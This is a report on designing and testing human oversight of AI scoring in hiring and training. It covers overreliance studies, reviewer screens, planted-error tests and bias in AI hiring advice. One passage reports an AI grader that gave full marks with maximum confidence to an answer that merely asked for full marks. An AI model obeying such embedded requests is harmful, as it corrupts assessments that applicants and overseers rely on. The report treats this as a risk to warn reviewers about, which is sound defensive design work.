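### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

In experiments before 2022, showing reviewers the score and the reasons for it together mostly failed to reduce overreliance. Many designers had hoped that the reasons would expose any mistake, making this a simpler remedy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains these results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of being right. In the study, explanations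 reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easy. Overreliance rose when the explanation was harder to understand and fell when the researchers paid more for correct work.

Schoeffer and colleagues raised a different problem, which they called the blind-adherence paradox. If an AI is right more often than the person using it, anything that makes the person follow it more will raise accuracy, even if the person gets no better at spotting its mistakes. A designer who looks only at accuracy would then wrongly conclude that the explanation had improved the person's judgement.

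Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show how large the effect can be. They asked 240 people whether used cars were fairly priced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or all of these. Accuracy in this set-up is:

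accuracy = 0.75 × (correct advice followed) + 0.25 × (wrong advice overridden)

When the screen showed only the advice, people followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice, so 61.8% of their decisions were correct. With everything on the screen, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%, which raised correct decisions to 66.9%. The fuller screen improved decisions overall, but people caught fewer errors. Both results were below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

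Written explanations alone had a milder effect. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Showing the separate verdicts was more harmful when both agreed and the AI was wrong, cutting overrides from 37.5% to 25.0%. People apparently took the agreement as proof, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed nothing.

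This matters for the criterion scores recommended earlier. Four good scores in a row look like four independent pieces of evidence, but if one language model produced them all, they may share the same mistake. The participants were ordinary car buyers who got no feedback on their decisions, so experienced recruiters might do better.

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Written reasoning made people follow wrong advice more and reject correct advice less, so their accuracy stayed about the same. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on either tendency. The tutors resisted wrong advice better than the others but also rejected more correct advice, and were slightly less accurate overall. Both groups did worse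 than the AI alone. Explanations also slowed people down, from 6 or 7 seconds per case to between 10 and 13.

Even the overreliance figures may include errors that the AI didn't cause. On the cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it were also wrong about half the time.

The two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. An explanation can help if it gives the reviewer something they can easily check, but a paragraph arguing for the score mostly gives them a reason to agree. Withholding part of the AI's help isn't a reliable fix. In a study cited in *AI Watchdog*, showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but less than showing the complete solution did.

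### What 410 HR managers understood

A reviewer who misreads an explanation cannot use it to check a score. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck tested how well human resources (HR) managers in Germany understood explanations of a ranking. They recreated a dashboard from a real vendor's advertising, which showed three applicants with their ranks and skill matches. The vendor's top-ranked applicant had a visibly lower skill match than the other two, and the screen did not explain why.

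All 410 managers first judged this baseline version. Each then saw one of three versions with explanations, assigned at random:

- **Important features** listed what had counted for each applicant, such as "expected salary" and "work experience".
- **What if?** gave counterfactuals, such as a lower rank if the expected salary rose above €49,000.
- **Ranking criteria** stated the model's general rules, such as more than five years' experience and an expected salary below €50,000.

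The managers rated each dashboard from 1 to 5 on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. Every explanation raised the average rating, from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for counterfactuals and from 2.85 to 3.11 for ranking criteria. The gains were statistically significant only among managers with medium or high self-rated AI literacy.

The results for understanding were different. The managers judged five factual statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering yes, no or "you can't tell". The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation appeared. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

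| AI literacy | Important features | What if? | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | **2.93 → 2.36** | **2.73 → 2.17** |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | **2.68 → 2.20** |
| High | **1.98 → 3.35** | 2.29 → 2.55 | **2.48 → 2.04** |

Showing the ranking criteria made every group worse at reading the dashboard, though people rated that version above the baseline. The only clear success was a rise from 1.98 to 3.35 among high-literacy managers who saw the important features.

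That rise of 1.37 may be partly due to chance, because the group started low, at 1.98. The other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. All three saw the same baseline dashboard before any explanation appeared, so they should have scored about the same. Guessing at random among three answers would give 1.67, so the lowest group did little better than guessing. A group that starts unusually low by chance tends to score higher the second time, whatever it sees. If this group had started at 2.39, midway between the other two, it would have gained 0.96.

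Kalff and Simbeck call the results astonishing and suspect a bias in that group, although the baseline differences in understanding between the experimental groups were not statistically significant. No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so the study can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of practice. Some benefit, of uncertain size, probably remains, since 3.35 is the highest score in the table and well above what the other high-literacy groups reached with their explanations.

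The losses also deserve some caution, because a strict correction for making nine comparisons would leave only two of the five changes significant, the large gain and the medium group's loss with ranking criteria. The study also tested how well people read a dashboard, but not whether they chose better candidates.

As with the shuffled explanations of job matches, approval is weak evidence of understanding. In *From Transparency to Acceptance*, a master's dissertation on recruitment, Duarte (2026) likewise found that explanations raised trust and perceived fairness without making people more willing to follow the recommendation. Self-rated expertise is also a poor guide to understanding, since the managers who rated their AI knowledge highest read the baseline dashboard worst. A team can use the same method on a small scale by writing five factual questions about its own screen and asking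 ten recruiters to answer them.

### Linking evidence to each criterion

If explanations help when they make checking easy, the reviewer should be able to get from a criterion score to its evidence in one click. For an interview, the click opens the transcript at the cited sentence, with the surrounding lines and a button that plays the recording. The rubric's anchor for that score appears alongside, so the reviewer can compare it with what the candidate said.

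Any written rationale should stay hidden until the reviewer has seen the evidence. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning increased overreliance but highlighted words did not, which supports this order. However, highlights draw the reviewer's attention to what the system used and away from what it missed, so the full transcript has to be easy to open and search. When a score is low, it is useful to check whether there is better evidence elsewhere in the file.

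A reviewer might take two minutes to open four passages and read a few lines around each. The screen can save some of that time by opening only the passages for criteria that could change the result. If an applicant would fail even with full marks for knowledge of the equipment, the reviewer can leave that criterion until last.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the scores marked "80% confident" are right. Calibration in *CHiLLER* depended strongly on the course, so an employer should check it separately for each job. A high-confidence score can still be wrong. One insufficiently adapted version of the paper's grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that just asked for full marks. The screen therefore needs a separate warning for text that addresses the grader.

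Developers can produce the confidence figure in several ways. Texas trains a second model to predict whether the engine's score will match a human's. Developers can also prompt a language model to output a confidence value, a method that *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tests in educational scoring. Another option is to score the same answer repeatedly and measure the spread, but this multiplies the computation required.

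Reviewers need to know what the uncertainty means for the decision. In the technician example, the total was 3.7, the cut-off 3.6 and the typical error about 0.3. Unlike a percentage such as "72% confident", a bar from 3.4 to 4.0 with a line at 3.6 shows at a glance that the score is too close to the cut-off to settle the case.

The cause of the uncertainty should appear next to the bar, because different causes call for different actions. A reviewer might listen to the recording if the audio was poor, or ask a colleague if a sentence fits two anchors. In the used-car experiment, people saw that the two verdicts conflicted but did not act on this, perhaps because nobody had told them what a conflict meant. Mishra and colleagues point out that the designs that did help people tell good advice from bad included information about how likely the advice was to be correct. If the system owner has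 found that scores with a certain warning are wrong one time in three, the warning should include that figure.

Answers that a machine scores with low confidence are often hard for people to score too. They frequently lie on the border between two score points, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). On short answers of this kind, two human scorers agreed 78.9% of the time in spring 2024, about 6 percentage points less than on a random sample. The scoring engine agreed with people 72.5% of the time. A single reviewer's score is therefore likely to be only somewhat more reliable than the machine's in these cases. A second reviewer doubles the reading time, so an employer might add one only when the first reviewer's change would reverse the result.

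### Recording an override

Reviewers should override a decision by changing a criterion score, and the software should then recalculate the total. If they can only replace "reject" with "invite", the record shows that they disagreed but not about what. For each file, the software should save the reviewer's first judgement, the system's scores, the final scores, the evidence opened, the reason given and the version of the model. Texas keeps both scores whenever a person rereads an answer, and the human score becomes official.

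Reasons are easiest to analyse if reviewers pick from a short list and can add a sentence:

- The evidence does not support the score.
- The system missed evidence.
- The recording or file was faulty.
- The criterion does not fit this job.
- The reviewer knows something that is not in the file.

The last reason deserves a second look, because it can cover both a real insight and a personal preference.

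Many organisations would ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the system. That makes agreeing quicker, which is a bad incentive on a screen meant to catch errors. But people also often override correct advice. In the used-car experiment, they did so in 20.8% of all decisions, and overrode wrong advice in 9.7%. A fair compromise is to ask reviewers to mark the passage that justifies their score, whether they keep the system's score or change it. This adds perhaps twenty seconds to each disputed criterion.

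The system owner shouldn't assume that reviewers' overrides are correct. Raikote and colleagues feed teachers' corrections back into their grading model, which improves with each round. In hiring, the same procedure could teach the model a recruiter's prejudices. A second person should confirm a sample of overrides before anyone trains a model on them. Finding out whether reviewers catch errors requires a separate test, with errors planted in advance.

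### One candidate's file

The screen for the technician's application could work in two steps. In the first, the left half shows the transcript, the recording and the CV, without the applicant's name or photograph. The right half lists the four criteria with their anchors. The screen shows neither the system's score nor the reason the file is in the queue. The reviewer scores each criterion and presses "save", which locks this first judgement.

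The second step adds the system's scores:

| Criterion | Reviewer's first score | System's score | Evidence cited by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fault | 4 | 4 | Transcript, 2:10 |
| Explains the fault clearly | 3 | 3 | Transcript, 3:05 |
| **Keeps accurate records** | **3** | **5** | **CV, page 1: headings and layout** |
| Knows this type of equipment | 2 | 2 | CV, page 2: one short course |
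| **Total (cut-off 3.6)** | **3.3** | **3.7** | |

The record-keeping row opens automatically because the scores differ by two points. It shows the cited part of the CV next to the anchor for a 5. Below the table, a bar shows the system's total with its range, and a line of text gives the reason for review: "The total is too close to the cut-off to decide on the score alone."

The screen then shows four buttons: keep the system's score, change it, ask the applicant for more evidence, or send the file to a colleague. The reviewer changes the 5 to a 3, marks the passage about routine record-keeping and selects "The evidence does not support the score". The correction reverses the result, so the software sends the file to a second reviewer, who starts at the first step and sees neither set of scores. The system owner receives a note that the model gave points for layout.

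## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

In the technician example, the reviewer noticed that a 5 for record-keeping was based on neat headings. An employer can't assume that most reviewers would notice this. It can't find out from records of overrides either, because nobody knows which of the accepted outputs were wrong. Before the system affects anyone's application, the team should test reviewers on outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer who clicks "accept" on every file doesn't meet that standard, even if they satisfy a rule that a human must take part.

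### Four things to measure

| Measure | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do reviewers like the explanation? | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Comprehension | Do they understand the system? | Factual questions, or predicting its next output |
| Reliance | Do they follow it? | How often they switch to its result after first disagreeing |
| Decision quality | Are the final decisions right? | Comparison with results known to be correct |

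Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) offers a ready-made scale of seven statements about an explanation, such as that it has enough detail, but warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. In the job-matching experiment described earlier, for example, people rated shuffled explanations about 7 out of 10.

To test comprehension, the same review suggests asking people to predict what the system will do with a new case, then to say how confident they are and why. Another option is a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for mistakes the tester has put into an explanation. The review recommends using more than one method, because their results can disagree. In one experiment it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do.

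Comprehension is also a poor proxy for decision quality. The review cites people who controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Conversely, a recruiter may know that a model rewards tidy layout and still miss an instance of it when tired.

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar on evaluating explanations, distinguishes trust, which it treats as a relationship between a person and a system, from reliance, which is behaviour that a tester can observe. Heavy reliance is good when the system is right and bad when it is wrong, so a figure for reliance means little until the tester separates those two cases. Separating them requires known answers, which let the team measure decision quality directly.

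Many published evaluations don't test whether reviewers catch the system's errors. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* and found that researchers often used unvalidated questionnaires and neglected to evaluate the explanation itself. Recruiters may prefer a new system to the old one for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

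### Building a test with planted errors

Suppose an employer has a few hundred past applications for technician jobs. Three experienced technicians judge each one independently, without seeing the system's output, and then try to agree on "invite" or "reject". The team sets aside any application the technicians can't agree on, because nobody could say whether a reviewer was right to override the system's output. Leaving these applications out makes the test somewhat easier than real work.

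The team then runs the system on 200 of the agreed applications. If it gets only 15 wrong, the team alters other outputs until 40 are wrong and 160 correct. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system could really make:

- It gives points for neat layout.
- It misses relevant evidence on a later page.
- It scores a faulty transcript of a good answer.
- It quotes the candidate correctly but under the wrong criterion.

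Some errors in the test should lead to a wrong invitation and others to a wrong rejection. Reviewers must be able to find each error from the file, or they can't be judged for missing it. How they respond to correct outputs matters as much as how they respond to wrong ones, since a reviewer could catch every error by overriding everything.

Reviewers should know that the system makes mistakes, but not how many or where. They should review their usual number of files at their usual speed. One wrong output in five is more than most employers would accept in live use, and people who keep finding errors probably keep looking for them. A second session with only a few errors among hundreds of correct outputs gives a more realistic result, though reviewers may do worse.

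The test needs four arms:

| Arm | What the reviewer sees | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The file | How well reviewers decide without the system |
| System alone | (no reviewer) | How often the system is right, here 160 times in 200 |
| Both | The file and the system's result | How many errors reviewers catch, and whether the system helps them |
| Both, with explanations | The file, the result and the explanation | What the explanation adds |

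The team assigns reviewers at random to the three human arms and uses the same 200 files in each. Nobody should see a file twice, because people may repeat their first choice. A screen that records a first judgement before showing the score also gives some evidence of how people perform alone, but reviewers may try less hard when they know they will see the score.

The employer should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that such a threshold comes from policy, not from the measurement. For example, a 90% success rate would be worrying for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but excellent for one who operates on spines. An employer might require that reviewers using the system make better decisions than either the reviewers or the system alone, and that they catch at least 30 of the 40 errors.

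Unfairness is harder to plant in a test than a factual mistake. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, note that a tester must first choose a standard of unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's oversight rules, explains why people may not share a standard. Two parties can look at the same figures for a hiring process and disagree about whether they prove it unfair. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to show that the AI misled the reviewer.

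The team can write down a standard, for example that applicants with equivalent evidence get the same result. It also has to test reviewers on batches, because a single file rarely reveals unequal treatment. It could give a reviewer 20 files in which the system marks down one group and check whether the reviewer reports the pattern.

### Telling better judgement from more deference

Suppose reviewers who see only the system's outputs override 24 of 40 wrong outputs and 16 of 160 correct ones. When they also see explanations, they override 18 wrong outputs and 8 correct ones. They miss more errors but override fewer correct outputs, so it isn't obvious whether the explanations helped.

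With signal detection theory, researchers can separately measure how well reviewers distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily they override outputs. The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some correct outputs arouse more than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides an output when suspicion passes a certain threshold.

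Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for correct outputs, measured in standard deviations. With H as the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and F as the share of correct outputs that they override, the formula is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 10% becomes −1.28. The formula assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output. A reviewer's d′ is 0 if they override both kinds equally often.

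Without explanations, d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. With explanations, d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.05) = −0.13 + 1.65 = 1.52. The threshold, c, is the average of z(H) and z(F) with the sign reversed, so a higher c means reviewers override less readily.

| | Result only | Result with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 24 of 40 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Correct outputs overridden | 16 of 160 (10%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
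| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Correct final decisions | 168 of 200 | 170 of 200 |

The explanation made reviewers defer to the system more often but did not make them better at telling its errors from its correct outputs. If it had improved their judgement, they might have caught 30 errors while still overriding 16 correct outputs, which gives a d′ of 1.96.

Accuracy rises from 84% to 85% with the explanation, but accuracy alone would mislead the team because reviewers also accept 22 wrong results instead of 16. With the explanation, they make eight fewer wrong overrides and miss six more errors. The explanation is therefore worth having only if a missed error is less than 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3, times as serious as a wrong override. An employer who considers wrongly rejecting an applicant much more serious than holding an unnecessary interview would want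 to do this calculation separately for each of the two directions of error.

Both arms are more accurate than the system alone, which is right 80% of the time. But if people working without the system were right on 172 files, or 86%, the employer would get better decisions by switching it off. The employer would then have to decide whether the time the system saves justifies the extra errors.

With only 40 errors, chance has a large effect. If all decisions were independent, the difference in d′ between the two arms would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The example therefore gives no sign of a benefit but can't rule out a modest one. Four times as many decisions would halve the difference needed. The change in the threshold, from 0.51 to 0.89, is just large enough to be significant. Averages can hide a reviewer who never overrides the system, so the team should also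 look at each person's results.

The frequency of errors matters just as much. Suppose the same reviewers, who catch 60% of errors and override 10% of correct results, work with a system that is wrong only 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would catch 12 of the 20 errors and override 98 correct results. The system alone would get 980 right, but with the reviewers the total would fall to 894. Reviewers who rarely see an error would probably override less often, but they might also miss more errors. Sending them only the doubtful files avoids much of this problem, because errors are more common in those files.

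If the threshold is wrong, the employer can change the instructions or tell reviewers how often the system errs. Reviewers with low sensitivity need better evidence on the screen, more time or more training. Langer and colleagues list features of the task, the system and the person that may affect the threshold or sensitivity. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected their ability to detect errors.

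### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Three large studies show whether human involvement removes the bias from decisions made with an AI whose advice favours one group. None of them reports a d′.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited US participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed 1,526 screening decisions from 528 of them. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's experimental group. The AI never recommended the fifth candidate, who was clearly unqualified.

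To make the four qualified candidates equal, the researchers had 40 other people rate AI-written work histories. They removed employment dates because raters had used them as a sign of quality, and kept the four histories with the most similar ratings for each job. They then used names and memberships of student and community groups to indicate race.

Participants first chose without advice. In three further scenarios, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such CVs, and also tested its mirror image. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

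| AI advice | Share of advice that favoured White candidates | Probability that a participant chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly. They resisted complete bias only a little, still favouring the recommended group about 85% of the time for low-paid jobs. The scenario without advice always came first, but practice cannot explain these results because opposite advice moved people in opposite directions.

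Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so even the strongest bias did not exclude either group. When the advice always favoured White candidates, the selection rates work out to about 95% for White candidates and 55% for non-White candidates. The adverse impact ratio falls from about 0.99 without advice to 0.58.

When two candidates are equally good, taking the recommended one is a reasonable way to break the tie, so these participants were not overlooking errors in the usual sense. The harm appears only over many decisions. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on a bias when the evidence doesn't settle the choice, but not that they would choose a weaker candidate on the AI's advice.

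Questionnaires would have missed much of the advice's influence. For well-paid jobs, even people who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to prefer White candidates when the advice always favoured non-White candidates. Among people who called the advice unimportant, choices barely changed when it always favoured the group that common stereotypes favour, but shifted by 49 points on average when it always favoured the other group. These people may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias.

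Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before they screened CVs. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how strongly people link race with status. These participants' choices were about 13% less stereotypical. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but no single comparison between groups was significant, so the result justifies another trial but not buying the training.

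Participants did not have to be recruiters. When asked about their experience in hiring or managing people, 39% chose "a small amount", the most common answer. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 scenarios (15%). The researchers excluded those scenarios, along with others that had the wrong mix of recommendations because of a mistake. An employer should try its own test on a few colleagues before using it, to find such faults while they are easy to fix.

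### HR and banking professionals who could earn more by following advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). An unusual strength of the experiment was that the "applicants" were real people who had already done the task for which the professionals were choosing them.

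For hiring, that task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For lending, applicants received money and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers trained models on these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

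The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every characteristic, such as "+ +" for being male. The researchers also told them whether relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

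Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would agree with the grades 50% of the time, so saying that the professionals "followed the advice about half the time" overstates the AI's influence on individual choices. They followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice, and on average they earned no more with an AI than without one.

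The small influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women. The generic AI also increased the disadvantage of Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove the existing preference for Germans. A small influence can shift the balance between groups if it works in the same direction in every case.

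The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) concludes that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Both conclusions fit the data. It is less clear that people used the AI selectively to serve their own prejudices, as the paper's conclusion suggests, because the paper's statistical analysis found that personal preferences affected choices just as much without an AI.

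Pay may have discouraged people from correcting the bias. The generic hiring model looked more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), although the researchers had no separate test data and warn that such figures may be too high. A professional who overrode discriminatory advice could therefore lose money. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants similarly said that in their jobs they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override advice and feedback on whether they had been right.

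The chosen applicants only did sums or repaid small amounts, and the professionals could not meet them or read their CVs. The paper reports earnings and choices but not how often people overrode wrong advice, although the researchers knew how every applicant had performed. An employer that copies this design should report that figure too.

### Recruiters with real vacancies

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* examines 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the Danish agency Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. An AI offered 100 candidates for each job. Recruiters looked at this list for 37,070 jobs before searching the database themselves, and skipped it for the other 21,695. The agency hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters.

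The researchers divided the share of available women who reached each stage by the share of available men who did. This measure is closely related to the adverse impact ratio.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted when recruiters used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
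| – of these, people from the AI list | 0.791 |
| – of these, people from the recruiters' own search | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the AI would have chosen alone. The best evidence compares the two groups across the same jobs, those where recruiters looked at the list. The list's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791.

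The advantage of using both over searching alone is less certain. Recruiters decided for each job whether to open the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. If they skipped it more often for jobs in which they contacted few women anyway, the combination would look fairer even if the list had no effect. Differences between recruiters are a less likely explanation, since they accounted for only 2.7% of the variation. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the text gives it as 0.063 but the averages in the table differ by 0.041.

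The paper suggests that closer attention made the lists fairer, because the ratio was higher among candidates whose details recruiters opened, and among those they contacted, than among those they only saw. That is plausible, but recruiters also select for suitability at each stage, and the women who appeared in the results may have fitted the jobs better than the men. The comparison group was every available CV, not every qualified candidate, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination.

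The study also does not show whether recruiters chose the right people, because Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire. It does know how candidates respond when contacted, and more balanced lists did not get fewer positive responses.

### Why the three results differ

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues | *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Online participants | HR and banking professionals | Recruiters at work |
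| Task | Choose three of five CVs | Choose one of two profiles, 12 times | Find people to contact, usually 15 to 25 |
| Time | Four minutes per choice | No limit described | Varied with workload |
| Stakes | Fixed payment | Payment linked to the choice | Real vacancies |
| Reasons for the advice | None described | A grade for each characteristic | None described |
| Race or gender | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
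| Effect of the advice | People largely copied it | People agreed with it slightly more often than chance | People chose a more balanced group than the AI did |

How closely people follow advice depends partly on what other information and options they have. In the American experiment, the candidates were equally good and the time limit was short, so participants had little besides the recommendation to guide them. The European professionals could compare six characteristics. They had also just stated which of these mattered to them and seen a summary of their answers, which may have encouraged them to stick to their preferences. The Danish recruiters could leave the AI's list and search for other people.

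Experience probably matters too, but it did not make people good judges of the advice. The professionals resisted recommendations that would have earned them more money. The explanations they saw stated that gender had affected the generic AI's grades, yet they followed that AI as often as the fair one, perhaps because nobody had told them what to do about the bias.

The studies agree more about outcomes for groups than about how closely individuals follow advice. Biased recommendations shifted the balance between groups in both experiments, even when people mostly made their own choices. In Denmark, recruiters chose a more balanced group from the AI's list than the list itself, but that group was still less balanced than the people the recruiters found afterwards. An employer therefore needs to measure both how many individual errors reviewers catch and each group's selection rate after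 review.

The studies differed in people, time, stakes and explanations all at once, so we cannot tell by comparing them which of these caused the results to differ. The employer could run a pilot to separate the effects of time and explanations, giving half its reviewers the usual five minutes per file and the other half ten, and showing explanations to half of each group. If the extra time raised d′ from 1.5 to 2.0 and the explanations had no effect, the employer would do better to pay for more hours of reading than for explanation software.

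## Giving learners and instructors feedback they can use

A learner reads an explanation to do better next time, unlike a recruiter, who reads it to judge whether a score is right. Feedback for learners therefore has to name something they can change, and it should be judged by how well they perform after it has stopped.

Suppose a trainee pilot keeps landing too far down the runway in a flight simulator. Feedback such as "You crossed the start of the runway ten knots too fast" gives the trainee a cause to correct, by slowing down earlier on the next approach. A landing score of 62 or the message "landed 300 metres late" would describe the result without showing how to improve it. If the simulator calls out the speed during every approach, the trainee may be landing well only by following the callouts. To find out what the trainee has learned, the instructor has to turn the callouts off and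 add something new, such as a crosswind.

A research group at McGill University has run several trials of such feedback on the same brain surgery simulator. Together, the trials show how hard it is to tell whether trainees are learning or just following the feedback.

### One session with the Virtual Operative Assistant

A session with the Virtual Operative Assistant, the surgical trainer that Mirchi and colleagues built, has four steps:

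1. The trainee removes a virtual tumour, with a suction instrument in the dominant hand and forceps in the other. The simulator records 54 variables 50 times a second, or about 810,000 numbers in a five-minute attempt.
2. Software reduces these numbers to the four metrics (force and acceleration of the forceps, bleeding, and the distance between the instrument tips) and compares each one with the average of the 50 original participants.
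3. A first screen gives the percentages for "skilled" and "novice". A second screen shows only the two safety metrics, force and bleeding, each in a green or a red zone. A red result comes with written and spoken advice and a video of a skilled surgeon.
4. If either safety metric is red, the trainee repeats the task. If both are green, a third screen shows the two movement metrics.

The model would probably class the invented trainee from the first section as skilled despite heavy pressure and bleeding. The second screen would show two red zones, and the trainee would go back to practise a lighter touch. Showing two metrics at a time also limits how much the trainee has to think about.

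The green zone sets a fairly low standard, because its border is the average of everyone in the original data, including novices. If the 28 skilled participants had kept the tips 10 mm apart on average and the 22 novices 20 mm, the border would be at 14.4 mm. A trainee who averaged 14 mm would be in the green zone, even though the tips were 4 mm farther apart than the skilled average. The scale also has no lower limit for any of its four measures. All four weights are negative, so pressing ever more gently keeps raising the score, even when a surgeon would press harder.

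A trainee who repeats a task until the screen turns green can also pass by luck. Suppose a trainee who is not ready has a 30% chance of passing any one attempt. The chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the instructor requires two passes in a row, it falls to 27%. The software can enforce the repetition, but an instructor should decide whether the trainee advances, after watching the last attempt and checking how much tumour is left.

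### Safer and slower students

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial, which assigned 70 medical students to the tutor, to remote instruction by senior neurosurgery residents, or to practice without feedback. The first two groups received feedback between attempts. A second AI system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored the students five times a second on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), and the researchers averaged these scores over each attempt.

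By the fifth practice attempt, students with the AI tutor had an average score of 0.14, compared with −0.62 for those with an instructor and −0.56 for those without feedback. On a more realistic tumour, with no further teaching, the AI group scored 0.53 higher than the instructor group. Surgeons who rated videos of that operation without knowing which group each student was in saw a much smaller gap. Their overall ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.63 for the AI group, 4.40 for the instructor group and 3.86 for the group without feedback, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

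The human teaching was also weaker than usual. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, instructors watched remotely on a screen and chose their advice from a prepared list. They did not know which metrics the AI used. The trial therefore shows that students can learn from the tutor, but its comparison with human teaching was biased in the tutor's favour.

Three of the four taught metrics improved more in the AI group than in the others. The fourth, bleeding, did not, which the researchers attribute to large differences between students. Another possible reason is that bleeding, like the pilot's late landing, results from many actions, so feedback about it doesn't tell the student what to do in the way that "press less hard" does.

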